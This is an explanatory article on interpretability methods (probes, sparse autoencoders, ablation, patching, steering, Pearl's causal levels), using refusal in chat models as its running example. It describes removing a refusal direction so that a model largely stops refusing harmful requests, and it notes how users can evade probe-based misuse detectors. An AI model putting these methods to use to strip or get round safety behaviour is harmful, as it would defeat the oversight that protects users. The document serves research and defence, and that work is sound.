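# Correlation, Causation and the Units of Analysis in Interpretability Research

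## What interpretability researchers study and how they test it

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a trained neural network does by examining the numbers inside it, which are the weights set by training and the intermediate values the network computes between an input and an output. This work is needed because developers write a training procedure that adjusts the weights over a great deal of data, and nobody decides what any particular weight is for. A company can therefore own a chat model that refuses to help with poisons without knowing how the model comes to refuse.

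*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes two broad approaches to interpreting a network. Researchers can reverse-engineer the network by breaking it into parts, guessing what each part does and testing the guesses. Or they can start from a human concept, such as harm, and look for a part of the network that corresponds to it. People loosely call both approaches "mechanistic interpretability". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reserves the term for work that examines a model's internals and also intervenes on them to support causal claims. Many of the field's arguments are about whether a given finding has that causal support, and whether the parts studied were sensible choices.

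### Inside a transformer

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, like most current chat models, is a transformer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked it to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. It refused because the mixture gives off chloramine, a toxic gas. It will write an advertisement for either substance alone.

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two kinds of component. One kind, the attention head, moves information between token positions. At each position, a head computes a "query" vector and compares it with "key" vectors from that position and earlier ones. It converts the matches into weights that sum to one, then uses them to take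 a weighted average of "value" vectors from the same positions. The bleach example requires some movement of this kind because neither word is objectionable alone, and information about both must reach one position before anything there can respond to the pair.

The second component, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a weight matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original size.

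Both components add their output to the vector they started from. Leaving out a rescaling step, the vector after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector once attention has made its addition. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Because it is a sum, they can ask how much each component put in, and can remove or swap one contribution while leaving the others alone. From the final total at the last position the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusals typically begin "I apologize", so Lindsey and colleagues took the first "I" as a stand-in for the decision to refuse.

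Any number or vector that the network computes along the way is an activation.

### Neurons, directions, subspaces and circuits

Interpretability researchers have several candidates for the unit of analysis, the thing an explanation describes. The oldest is the neuron, one coordinate of a layer's activations, usually taken inside the MLP just after the nonlinear function. ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so the coordinate axes there affect the computation. Nothing singles out the axes of the residual stream in this way. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with word embeddings, the vectors that represent words. Applying a random invertible linear map to the embeddings and its inverse to the weights that follow leaves the model's behavior unchanged but changes what every coordinate means.

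Language models rarely have a single neuron that is active only for harmful requests. A more typical neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes a neuron that may respond to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Sharkey and colleagues note that attention heads are polysemantic too.

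A direction is a vector in activation space that can draw on every coordinate. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) use a simple method to construct a direction for refusal. They ran a model on 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 harmless ones, recorded the residual stream at a fixed token, averaged each set and subtracted one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length one, is the direction $r$. For a new activation $x$, the projection $x \cdot r$ (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) measures how strongly the direction is present.

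A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that a network is said to represent, such as "this request is harmful", though rival definitions exist. It is important to distinguish the property from the vector, because a vector found by subtracting averages will pick up whatever differs between the two sets of prompts. Harmfulness and refusal are hard to separate this way, since they nearly always occur together in a well-behaved chat model, but they are different. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS, the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests has a cosine of 0.16 with the direction for refusal, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle.

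Sometimes one direction does not seem to be enough. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a search for sets of perpendicular directions such that any mixture of them, with no negative weights, also controls refusal. The search found such sets, with up to five directions, in every model tested. The mixtures form a cone inside a subspace, which is the set of all combinations of the same directions with any weights, including negative ones.

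A circuit is a subgraph of a network's components and the connections between them, proposed as the way the network carries out a behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues traced one for a model's response to a blunt request for bomb-making instructions. The word "bomb" activates units for weapons. Together with the word "make", these activate units for making a bomb, and then units for dangerous weapon requests. Those units, along with others that mark the text as a dialogue with an assistant, activate units for harmful requests and refusals, which raise the probability of the output "I". The team traced this circuit in a substitute model, trained to imitate the original's MLP layers with more readable parts, so they treat such diagrams as hypotheses and check them by altering activations in the original. A proposed circuit's faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour under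 a stated test.

### Superposition

The superposition hypothesis is the usual explanation for why training would produce a neuron that responds to both cities and date formats. It holds that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. If there are more features than neurons, each feature cannot have a neuron of its own, so every neuron ends up helping to represent several.

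Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in a tiny network, which they trained to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and then recover them through a ReLU. When all the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones on separate axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, pointing at the corners of a pentagon.

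An idealised regular pentagon shows the problem with this arrangement and why it is tolerable when features are rare. The directions are numbered in order around the circle, 72 degrees apart, and each has length one. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, projecting onto its neighbours, 2 and 5, gives 0.31, although neither is present. Projecting onto 3 and 4 gives −0.81, which the ReLU turns into zero. The 0.31 is interference, and it is small enough for the network to tolerate or filter out. If features 1 and 3 are both present at strength 1, their vectors add up to one that points exactly along direction 2. The projection onto 2 is then 0.62, while the projections onto 1 and 3 fall to 0.19, so the strongest reading is for a feature that is absent. Collisions like this would do serious damage if they were common, but they are rare when each feature seldom occurs.

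Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, citing 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues in which such neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Elhage and colleagues were unsure how much of their results from toy models would carry over to real networks.

### Sparse autoencoders

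If the meaningful directions do overlap, someone has to find them without knowing in advance what they are. The main tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small second network trained on the activations of the first. It has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation $h$ and produces a much longer list of numbers, $z$. The decoder tries to rebuild $h$ from that list:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

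Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a direction in the original activation space, and the columns together make up the dictionary. One entry of $z$, with its direction, is a latent. Training starts from random weights, which a number called the seed determines, and adjusts them to make the following loss small on average over a large body of text:

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

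The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $z$, multiplied by $\lambda$, which the researcher chooses. This penalty pushes most entries to zero, so that the SAE describes each activation with a few latents. Counting the active latents would express the aim more directly, but the gradient of that count is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't minimize it. Researchers usually fix the dictionary directions at length one. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the entries of $z$ and lengthening the directions to match, without making $z$ sparser.

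Take an activation with three coordinates, $h = (1.3,\ 2.2,\ 0.6)$, and set the decoder's offset $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ to zero. Two latents are active. The first has direction $(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$ and value 2, the second has direction $(0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8)$ and value 1. The decoder adds them up:

$$\hat h = 2\,(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0) + 1\,(0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8) = (1.2,\ 2.2,\ 0.8).$$

The misses are 0.1, 0 and −0.2, so the squared error is 0.05. The entries of $z$ sum to 3, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ the loss is $0.05 + 0.3 = 0.35$.

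Another description uses three latents along the coordinate axes, with values 1.3, 2.2 and 0.6. It rebuilds $h$ perfectly, but its entries sum to 4.1, so its loss is 0.41, which is higher than that of the two-latent description. When $\lambda$ is lowered to 0.01, the three-latent description has the lower loss, 0.041 against 0.08, so the "best" decomposition depends partly on the researcher's choice of $\lambda$.

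The penalty also lowers the values of latents that are clearly present. Later designs avoid this, for example by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest values. Latents come without labels, so people, or language models working for them, read the passages on which a latent is most active and propose a name.

Joad and colleagues used existing SAEs to identify latents associated with refusal. For each latent, they computed how often it was active on harmful prompts that the model had refused, and subtracted how often it was active on harmless prompts that the model had answered. A latent active on 90% of the first set and 10% of the second would score 0.8. The highest-scoring latents included a core shared by many kinds of refusal and a long tail tied to particular subjects or styles of refusal.

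### Probing, ablation, patching and steering

A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, trained to predict some property from a model's activations. To probe for refusal, a researcher runs the model on many prompts and records its activations without changing them, labels each prompt by whether the model refused, fits the classifier, and measures its accuracy on prompts not used to fit it.

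The other techniques change the model's computation. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero or to its average. To ablate a direction $r$ of length one from an activation $x$, researchers compute $x' = x - (x \cdot r)\,r$, which leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. When Joad and colleagues removed a direction derived from safety refusals, the model largely stopped refusing harmful requests. It still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that it had other reasons to decline, such as missing information or an ability it lacked.

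Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from another. For example, a researcher could run the model on the bleach-and-ammonia request, save the activation at some layer and position, then run the model on the bleach-only request with the saved activation pasted in. If the model now refuses to advertise bleach, something in the pasted activation matters for refusal.

Steering adds a chosen direction $r$ to an activation $x$, giving $x' = x + \alpha r$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Steering experiments need a control because a large enough push might change a model's output whatever its direction. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, adding the harmfulness direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and, at first, 23% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In a Llama rerun that matched the size of the push and compared it with a random direction,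 the harmfulness direction flipped no replies.

### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, and evidence from one level is not enough by itself to answer a question at a higher one. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies these levels to interpretability, using refusal as its worked example.

The lowest level is association, which concerns whether certain activations occur together with refusal. Let $y$ be whether the model refuses and $h$ the activation. They are associated if knowing $h$ changes the probability of refusal, $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$. A successful probe shows that refusal is decodable from this layer. It does not show that the model represents refusal there, let alone that the layer computes it, because some earlier layer might encode a different property that influences both the activation and the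 refusal. Harmfulness is an obvious candidate, since it reliably coincides with refusal. Joshi and colleagues also place SAEs and the names people give to latents at this level, since a name that predicts when a latent is active has only passed a test of association.

The next step is intervention, which tests whether changing the activation $h$ changes the refusal. Pearl writes $do(h := \tilde h)$ for setting $h$ to a chosen value from outside, and researchers compare $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$ with the ordinary rate $p(y)$. Ablation, patching and steering are all interventions. A positive result supports the claim that intervening at this place changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that the place is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will persist under a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals).

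The experiments of Joad and colleagues show why it is risky to speak of "the" refusal direction. They computed eleven refusal directions from eleven kinds of prompt. The directions differed considerably, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 and some pairs close to perpendicular. Yet steering along any of them had much the same effect, increasing refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. A researcher who had tested only one of the eleven would have had a clean interventional result but no grounds for thinking that direction unique. Joad and colleagues say that they do not offer their interventions as proof that the directions mediate refusal.

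The highest level is the counterfactual, which concerns a single case that has already happened. For example, if a jailbreak prompt got a model to comply, a researcher might ask what change to the model's activations would have made it refuse. The answer supports a claim about that run only. Extending it to other prompts requires a structural model that specifies which variables depend on which. Pearl's procedure requires such a model even for the single case. The researcher first infers the background conditions behind what happened, then makes the change, then works out the consequences with those conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary patching carries out only the second step.

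That seems too strict for raw activations in a neural network. A doctor cannot give the same patient the same illness twice, but a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation altered and, with random sampling switched off, see exactly what the model would have produced. Counterfactuals about a concept, such as "had the model recognised the request as harmful", are harder to test because someone must decide which activations may change along with the recognition and which must stay fixed. Joshi and colleagues themselves list when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers as an open question.

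In causal inference, the estimand is the quantity a study sets out to measure. For a probe, it is how well one can decode refusal from the activations, and for steering, it is how much adding the direction changes the refusal rate. An estimand is identifiable if only one value is consistent with the evidence and assumptions. A high probe score does not identify the effect of an intervention, because it is consistent with both a large effect and no effect.

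Pearl's levels describe what kind of evidence supports an explanation. Which objects the explanation should be stated in is a separate question, and an explanation can have strong evidence but poorly chosen objects, or the reverse. Zeroing a neuron is a proper intervention, but if the neuron also responds to dates and city names, a change in the refusal rate is little evidence of how the network handles harm. An SAE latent might track harmful requests almost perfectly without anyone having checked whether the model's output depends on it. The complaint that interpretability deals in correlations is about evidence. A separate complaint, about the objects, is that neurons, latents and circuits come out differently when someone repeats the analysis, and more interventions on the same objects will not necessarily answer it.

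## The view that most interpretability findings are correlational

Critics of interpretability research mostly accept that its methods find real patterns in activations, but they object that observation alone can't show what the network does with those patterns, and that researchers often write as though it could. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the method supports. The objection applies most directly to probes and to the labels that language models write for SAE latents, since neither probing nor labeling changes anything in the network.

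### Decodable but unused

Suppose a researcher trains a probe for refusal on 100 prompts, half of which the model refused. Weapons are mentioned in 48 of the 50 refused prompts and 3 of the 50 answered ones. A probe that predicts refusal only from whether a prompt mentions weapons will be right on 48 refused prompts and 47 answered ones, for a score of 95%.

The researcher then writes a second set in which topic and refusal are independent, with 25 prompts for each of the four combinations. It includes questions about the history of gunpowder, which the model answers, and requests for help with tax fraud, which it refuses. The same probe on the same model now gets 50 of the 100 right, which is chance level. Its 95% accuracy on the first set depended on how those prompts happened to pair topic with refusal.

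A probe can also mislead when it decodes the right property, because the network may not use that property. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $h = (h_1, h_2)$, and everything after it computes $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(3h_1)$. If $h_2$ is 1 for sentences in the past tense and 0 for the rest, a probe will recover tense perfectly, but changing $h_2$ never changes $y$. Real networks are more complicated, but their later layers also multiply activations by weight matrices, which can map some directions almost to zero.

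Training can leave a network with information that is useless for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some only on pairs of sentences whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so tense could not help with the decision. A probe on one of these networks still identified tense in new sentences 82.8% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. A probe on a network trained on an equally large sample with mixed tenses scored 82.9%.

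Much of that information came from the word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the two scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and almost equal. They also built an artificial task about the first letters of strings and inserted the letter "c" into half the strings at random. A probe detected the "c" with accuracy well above chance, although the letter was irrelevant to the task. These small networks predate today's language models, so the percentages may not carry over. But the experiment still shows that a probe can detect information irrelevant to a network's task, which is enough to support the argument.

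### Controls for probes

The probe may also learn the task itself, rather than reveal what the model has learned. If the activations preserve the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, using 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising which word has which tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

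A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random tags, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26. Accuracy on the real task alone would barely distinguish the two probes. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26), perhaps because the first makes it easier to recognise individual words.

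*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are trivial and unlike real language, because a word like "love", for example, must always be a noun or always a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly one can transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, which reflects both a probe's accuracy and the effort it needs.

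Researchers still use control probes, adapting them to the shortcut they want to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching works more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The controls therefore use labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average margin was 0.28 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 with Qwen 2.5 7B.

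Controls like these rule out a probe that memorises or reads position, but they don't show whether the network uses what the probe finds. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Amnesic Probing* by removing a property from the activations of BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides, and measuring how much its predictions worsened. They trained a linear classifier to find the property, projected the activations to remove the classifier's directions, and repeated both steps until no linear classifier could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered activations to BERT's final word-prediction step. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Without any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly, because the words were visible to it in this version of the test.

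| Property | Commonest label (%) | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction after removing the property (%) | Word prediction after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named-entity type | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
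| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the critics' best example, because a probe finds them easily but removing them did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the damage from removal (about 0.09), although six points are too few to show much.

People sometimes overstate this result. Elazar and colleagues intervened just before the output, and they suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When they hid the words to be predicted, as BERT's training does, removing phrase boundaries lowered its accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, slightly more than random removal. So "barely used at this stage" would be a fairer description than "unused".

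In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for three of the properties and found that the removal method was cruder than it had seemed. For two of the properties, random removal did more damage than targeted removal. The method removed 765 directions for fine-grained parts of speech, and BERT's vectors have only 768 coordinates, so almost nothing was left whether the directions were targeted or random. A more precise method removed 45 directions and lowered word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 65.4%, while removing 45 random directions left it at 93.9%. This supports the original conclusion that BERT uses parts of speech, but the effect is much smaller than the first experiment suggested. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues lacked the data to retest phrase boundaries.

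### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights raised the same problem, and they are easier to mistake for an explanation because they already look like one. Researchers used to display them as a heat map over the input, assuming that the highlighted words caused the output. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this assumption in *Attention is not Explanation*, using recurrent networks (an older design that reads text in sequence) with one attention layer on top.

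They first compared the attention on each word with how sensitive the output was to that word. In recurrent networks, the rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, averaged 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for posts about baseball and hockey. In simpler networks that processed each word separately, it was around 0.65 for both. The difference is probably because a recurrent network's vector for one word also contains information about its neighbours, so attention to a position is not the same as attention to the word there.

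Jain and Wallace then searched for different attention weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative review, the network attended strongly to "waste", but they found weights that emphasised "was" instead and produced practically the same output. They argued that if both sets of weights fit the prediction equally well, neither explains it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but not the second argument. Jain and Wallace had constructed the alternative weights separately for each review, and no trained network had produced them. Besides, a second possible explanation does not make the first one wrong. Wiegreffe and Pinter also showed that some of the tasks hardly needed attention. On one set of news articles, a network with equal weights on every word scored 0.960, against 0.964 with learned weights, so changing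 the weights there unsurprisingly made little difference.

In a more positive test, they trained networks to make the same predictions while attending to different words. They then gave different sets of weights to a simple classifier that looked at words one at a time. On film reviews, the classifier scored 0.905 with the ordinary attention weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. On hospital records of diabetes, the alternative weights (0.503) again scored well below the ordinary ones (0.753), but above equal weights (0.404). For anaemia, the alternative weights did just as well as the ordinary ones.

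This shows that attention weights usually contain information about which words matter for the task. But a second classifier extracted that information, so the result is about decodability. Testing whether a network's output depends on where it attends requires changing the attention in that network. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, did this in four small language models, biasing attention towards articles, prepositions and punctuation, which they had reason to think helped the models keep track of context. Attention to those tokens rose by 16% to 24% in the models where they report checking it. Predictions did not improve in two models, seemed to get worse in a third, and changed in both directions in the fourth, for a net effect near zero. However, they confirmed the rise in attention only at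 a distance of five tokens, and some of the null results are for distances of 40 to 90, where the effect on attention may have been weaker.

### Automatic labels for latents

An SAE can have millions of latents, too many for people to name, so researchers use language models to name them. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a typical procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran a model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each latent was active. For each latent, they took 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, marked the tokens where it was active, and asked Llama 3.1 70B to describe what the excerpts had in common. One latent was active in phrases such as "forced to retreat" and "quickly circle back", and its description was about words for movement, often a return or reversal.

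The description is then scored by how well a language model can use it to pick out, from a fresh mixture of excerpts, the ones in which the latent is active. An earlier method, which Bills and colleagues introduced for neurons in 2023, asks the model to predict how strongly the neuron responds to each token. Its score is the correlation coefficient between the predicted and actual activations.

What a score means depends on the details of the test. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, uses 14 passages per latent, ten chosen at random and four on which the latent is active. Since most latents are inactive on most text, a judge that always answered "inactive" would be right about 71% of the time. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based only on the excerpts with the strongest activations tend to be too narrow, while sampling excerpts evenly across all activation strengths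 can make them too vague. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) proposes skipping the description and judging directly whether a latent's excerpts belong together, because a score based on a description partly measures how well it was written.

Even a perfect score would be evidence only at the lowest of Pearl's levels, since nobody changes the latent or looks at the model's output. The description predicts when the latent is active in one collection of text, and the pattern may not hold in another, as happened with the refusal probe on the second set of prompts. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which people gave very different meanings to the same directions in BERT depending on the dataset the examples came from. Joshi and colleagues note that labels can also score well on random structure.

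Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and give an example. One latent in Google's Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. They therefore add a score based on intervention, which at least measures the latent's effect on the output. They generate text with and without a change to the latent, then test whether a language model assigns the proposed description a higher probability given the changed text.

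### A precedent in neuroscience and a broader attack

When neuroscientists began decoding information from brain recordings, they faced the problem that the brain may not use everything that can be decoded. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite a 2018 study of human vision by Grootswagers and colleagues. The category of an object could be decoded across much of the visual system, but only some of those representations predicted how people categorised what they saw. Linking a representation to behaviour is a useful further test, but the link is still a correlation. Hu and colleagues recommend removing or changing the information and checking whether later steps change as expected, which is much easier in an artificial neural network than in a person.

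Hendrycks and Hiscott make a broader criticism in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that large networks are complex systems, like the weather, and that nobody forecasts the weather by following molecules. A model's weights can fill terabytes, but a person can only take in an explanation of perhaps a paragraph. An explanation that short will leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They also review a decade of methods that they consider disappointing. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, hardly changed when researchers randomised some of a network's layers. Researchers studying DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model took months to find components involved in one task, and those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott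 conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" and that the field should get fewer resources.

The argument about compression is strongest against the hope of explaining a whole model, but many uses require much less. Sharkey and colleagues note that monitoring a model for one kind of behaviour might require understanding it only on a narrow range of tasks, whereas formal verification, a mathematical proof that the model meets a specification, might require understanding it on the whole range. The point about rare cases is harder to answer, because an explanation of typical behaviour could be correct and still fail on the inputs a safety team cares about.

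Sharkey and colleagues concede that researchers have often treated hypotheses as conclusions, and that interpretability tools have not been consistently useful in fair comparisons with other methods. Still, calling the track record "roughly nonexistent" seems too strong. Joshi and colleagues, who are themselves critical, cite a 2023 study by Schut and colleagues in which concepts extracted from a chess-playing network helped grandmasters improve.

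Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering that they have used themselves. This may be a better level of description, but the correlational objection still applies. A direction that distinguishes honest from dishonest statements is only an association until someone intervenes on it. Hendrycks and Hiscott also suggest brain scans as a model for interpretability, since scans show which areas are associated with which ideas. Findings of that kind left neuroscientists unsure what information the brain was using.

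### Probes as detectors

The best reply to the critics is that some uses of interpretability don't require a causal claim. A barometer helps predict storms without causing them. Similarly, a developer who wants to flag conversations about making poisons can train a probe on the model's activations without asking whether the model uses the direction the probe found. The probe only has to stay accurate on new conversations. Sharkey and colleagues otherwise insist that probes only generate hypotheses about causes, but they accept that a correlation may be enough if it holds on the data where the probe will be used.

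That condition is hard to meet. Suppose a probe catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. It would be 95% accurate on a test set with equal numbers of each. But if only one request in 1,000 is harmful in practice, then among 100,000 requests the probe will catch 95 of the 100 harmful ones and also flag 4,995 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the requests it flags will be harmful. A developer could still use it as a first filter before a slower check, but could not let it block users by itself.

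The correlation may also fail to hold on new data. Activations have thousands of coordinates, so a probe can fit many accidental patterns, and Sharkey and colleagues recommend testing on data that differs from the training set in ways that matter for the task. Joshi and colleagues cite cases in which probes failed when the data changed. They argue that causal questions therefore matter even to someone who only wants a detector, because nobody can predict when a probe will fail without knowing what it relies on.

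This seems right especially for misuse, where people have a reason to break the correlation. If the probe responds to weapon words, a user can describe the weapon without them. But showing that the network uses a direction would not guarantee a reliable detector either, because a new kind of request might produce the same output without using that direction. In both cases developers have to test the probe on prompts that separate the harm from what usually accompanies it, and these tests cover only the cases developers think of.

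## The view that intervening on the network answers the complaint

Researchers who favour interventions agree that a probe can't show what a network uses. They propose altering one activation and rerunning the network on the same prompt, which works because a network, unlike a brain, can be rerun exactly. If the output differs, the alteration caused the difference, because nothing else changed.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, make the general case. They compare neural networks to the weather, as Hendrycks and Hiscott do, but draw a different conclusion. Networks and the weather both have many small interacting parts, which scientists can describe using fewer, larger variables. In a network, researchers can also measure and set the small parts exactly, so they can test whether a proposed description is right. In one sense they already know all the causes, since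 the weights and the input determine every output. They still have to find out whether a simpler account, in terms people understand, correctly describes what the numbers do.

### The effect of one component

A competent model completes the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives a corrupted prompt, for which the right answer is "John". Researchers often measure the output with logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. Here the measure is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

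Suppose this difference is 3.0 on the clean prompt, so the model gives "Mary" about 20 times the probability of "John". On the corrupted prompt it is −1.0, so "John" is 2.7 times as probable as "Mary". The researcher runs the clean prompt again, but replaces the output of one attention head with what that head produced on the corrupted prompt. The difference is now 1.0.

To say what this measures, let $x$ be the clean prompt and $x'$ the corrupted one. Let $M(x)$ be the activation that the head produces on $x$, and let $Y(x, m)$ be the logit difference when the model reads $x$ with the head's activation set to $m$. The total effect of changing the prompt is

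$$\mathrm{TE} = Y(x', M(x')) - Y(x, M(x)) = -1.0 - 3.0 = -4.0.$$

Adding and subtracting $Y(x, M(x'))$, the result of the patched run, splits the total into two parts:

$$\mathrm{TE} = \underbrace{Y(x, M(x')) - Y(x, M(x))}_{1.0\,-\,3.0\,=\,-2.0} + \underbrace{Y(x', M(x')) - Y(x, M(x'))}_{-1.0\,-\,1.0\,=\,-2.0}.$$

The left-hand term is the natural indirect effect, the change that reaches the output through this head. It is called "natural" because the head is set to a value it produces on some prompt, rather than to an arbitrary value such as zero. The right-hand term is the effect of changing the prompt while the head is held at its corrupted value. In this example, −2.0 of the total effect of −4.0 passes through the head.

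*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) defines a component's importance by this formula. Researchers can calculate it exactly for a single pair of prompts. To describe a behaviour in general, they average it over many pairs, although a component's effect can vary a great deal from one pair to the next. The exact calculation takes two runs per prompt for every connection in the network, so researchers often estimate it from gradients instead.

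The choice of corrupted prompt determines what the experiment can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that process the landmark's identity, while patching in activations from an Italian translation of the first prompt locates the parts that process language. Neither experiment will find parts that behave the same way on both of its prompts. Setting a component to zero is less selective, because it removes everything the component contributes.

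### Removal and restoration

Researchers can patch in either direction. In "noising", they paste a corrupted activation into the clean run and check whether the behaviour breaks. In "denoising", they paste a clean activation into the corrupted run and check whether the behaviour returns. Heimersheim and Nanda, who use these terms, warn that the two can give different results for the same component.

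To see why, suppose that components A and B feed a logic gate that outputs either "A AND B" or "A OR B", and that A and B are both 1 in the clean run and both 0 in the corrupted run.

| Output | Clean run | Corrupted run | Clean run with A removed | Corrupted run with A restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A OR B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With the AND gate, A looks essential when a researcher removes it and useless when a researcher restores it. With the OR gate, the results are reversed. The same is true of B, so a researcher who tested the OR gate only by removing one component at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though the output depends entirely on A and B.

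The gates also show that indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. Each gate has a total effect of −1, but by the formula above, A and B each have an indirect effect of 0 in the OR gate and −1 in the AND gate. So saying that one head carries half the effect means that corrupting that head alone does half the damage. The effects of the other components need not add up to the other half.

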